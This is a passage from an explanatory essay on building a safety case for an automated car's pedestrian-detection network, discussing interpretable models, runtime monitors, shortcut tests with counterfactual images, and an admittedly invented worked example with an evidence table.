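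An average miss rate can also hide a higher risk to some people. SMIRK's requirements allow the network to miss up to 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres. If the misses occurred at random, the chance of missing the same person in five consecutive frames would be 0.07⁵, about one in 600,000, but if the network always missed the same 7% of people, the chance would be 7%. Borg and colleagues partly address this with a separate requirement for five-frame sequences. When a network fails such a requirement, counterfactual images could help developers work out what the missed people have in common.

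### Models that people can read

Rudin, who objects to post hoc explanation, would replace the black box with an interpretable model. The ventilator study is a small test of how much performance this might lose. Jia and colleagues measured how often each model would give a higher score to a randomly chosen patient of one class than to one of the other. The convolutional network they chose, and explained afterwards, scored 0.923, logistic regression 0.827 and a decision tree 0.808. But a second, simpler neural network scored only 0.784, so using a black box didn't guarantee better performance. Jia and colleagues also didn't test interpretable models designed for the task, the kind Rudin recommends.

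Images need a different design, because a weighted list of pixels isn't readable. Prototype networks, such as the one in *This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2019), compare parts of a picture with typical parts learned in training and add up the similarity scores. The explanation for a bird's label might be that its head resembles a particular head in the training set. The network does use these scores, but it calculates them from internal features that may not match what a person sees. Hoffmann and colleagues showed in *This Looks Like That... Does It?* (2021) that image compression and barely visible noise could change which parts the network treated as similar.

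Concept bottleneck models, which Koh, Nguyen and colleagues described in 2020, estimate named concepts, then use only those estimates to choose the label. A doctor can correct a concept and see whether the diagnosis changes. Mahinpei and colleagues found in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021) that the estimates can carry information unrelated to the named concepts.

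Suppose a model diagnoses pneumonia when its "opacity" estimate exceeds 0.7. For the same opacity, the model estimates 0.9 if the X-ray has the hospital's mark and 0.6 if it doesn't. The doctor reads "opacity" as the reason for the diagnosis, although the mark determined the result. Forcing each estimate to be 0 or 1 would let less information about the mark leak into it, but the mark could still change the estimate from 0 to 1.

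An interpretable model still makes the assessor's work easier, because any leak has to pass through a few named values that she can inspect. A prototype or concept model is therefore the better choice if it performs about as well as a black box. Counterfactual images remain useful with such a model, because the team should still edit the mark and check whether the "opacity" estimate changes.

### Confidence estimates and monitors

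The remaining option is to keep the black box and surround it with other software. *Explainable AI for Safe and Trustworthy Autonomous Driving* (2024) proposes monitors, some of them interpretable, that check a black-box detector's pedestrian detections and can act as a fallback. EASA also asks for monitoring of confidence and the operating domain.

The value of a monitor depends on where it sits in the system. In SMIRK, the radar first reports an object less than four seconds from collision, and the network classifies whether it is a pedestrian. If so, an anomaly detector checks whether the image resembles the training data, and a set of rules then rejects implausible detections, such as a pedestrian in mid-air. Because these checks run only after the network detects a pedestrian, they can stop the car from braking for a traffic cone but can't recover a pedestrian the network has missed.

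Borg and colleagues guarded against false alarms because they judged that a driver can still brake for a pedestrian the system misses, but cannot counteract sudden braking by the system. A car without an attentive driver would need a monitor that examines every radar alert, including those the network dismisses.

A monitor that detects unfamiliar input can't be relied on to catch a shortcut that works on familiar input. A confidence estimate may not catch it either, because a network can be very confident in a prediction based on a shortcut. In addition to performance tests, a safety case therefore needs shortcut tests to look for faults in what the network learned and monitors to protect against conditions the developers didn't train for.

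### A fragment for the pedestrian detector

The example below is set in SMIRK's operating domain, which consists of single-lane rural roads in clear daylight, with the sun overhead, a top speed of 70 km/h and at most one pedestrian. At that speed the car covers 78 metres in four seconds, so the detector has to work at distances of up to about 80 metres. The detector and results below are invented, but the limits on misses and false alarms come from Borg and colleagues.

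Suppose a counterfactual search keeps erasing the small shadow at the pedestrian's feet. A team takes 300 frames from separate encounters in which the detector found the person, and erases only the shadow. The detector now misses 45 of the 300 people. With a control edit of the same size elsewhere on the road, it misses 3. The team concludes that the detector often depends on the shadow.

The detector's reliance on shadows is harmless only while the sun is out and everyone in the operating domain casts one. A passing cloud could take the car outside that domain and make the detector miss people at the same moment, and a monitor like SMIRK's would never examine those frames. The team therefore adds pictures of people under cloud to the training data and retrains the network. After retraining, erasing the shadows in 300 new frames does not cause the network to miss anyone.

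The fragment's top claim is that the detector recognises pedestrians well enough for the car to brake safely within this domain. The table shows what supports the claims beneath it.

| Claim | What the counterfactual images support | What other evidence must carry |
|---|---|---|
| The team has identified the important triggering conditions | Candidates, such as a missing shadow | Hazard analysis, accident records and road trials |
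| The test pictures represent the operating domain | Hints about missing kinds of picture | Counts of real pictures for each condition |
| The detector misses at most 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres | Nothing | An independent test on unedited pictures |
| It reports at most one false pedestrian per 1,000 pictures | Nothing | The same test, with cones, boxes and other objects |
| Erasing only the shadow loses fewer than 1% of detections | Most of the claim, through 300 edits with controls | Real pictures of people under cloud |
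| Shortcuts affect fewer than 1.7% of decisions | Part of the claim, through an audit of 300 decisions that finds none | Planted-shortcut tests that justify the 60% detection rate, and reports from the road |
| The monitor recognises conditions outside the domain | A few extra test pictures | Tests with real cloud and fog, on every radar alert |
| The car brakes in time | Nothing | Measurements of processing time, and track tests |

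Each performance claim needs its own sample size. If the detector misses 50 of 1,000 pedestrians in the independent test, the 95% upper bound on its miss rate is about 6.3%, which meets the 7% limit. About 3,000 pictures without a false detection would be enough to show that the detector meets the limit on false pedestrians. The pictures again have to be independent and typical of the domain.

An assessor can test how much the safety case depends on counterfactual images by crossing out their column in the evidence table. The claims about misses, false alarms and braking keep all their evidence. The claim about shadows loses most of its support, and the list of triggering conditions may lose an entry that nobody would have thought of without the images.

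If the carmaker retrains the network, the results in the table describe only the old version. Jia and colleagues recommend generating new explanations after every update. Running the new network on the stored shadow edits is quick and gives an early warning if the dependence returns. But if the developers have used those frames to improve the network, the updated safety case needs 300 new frames.
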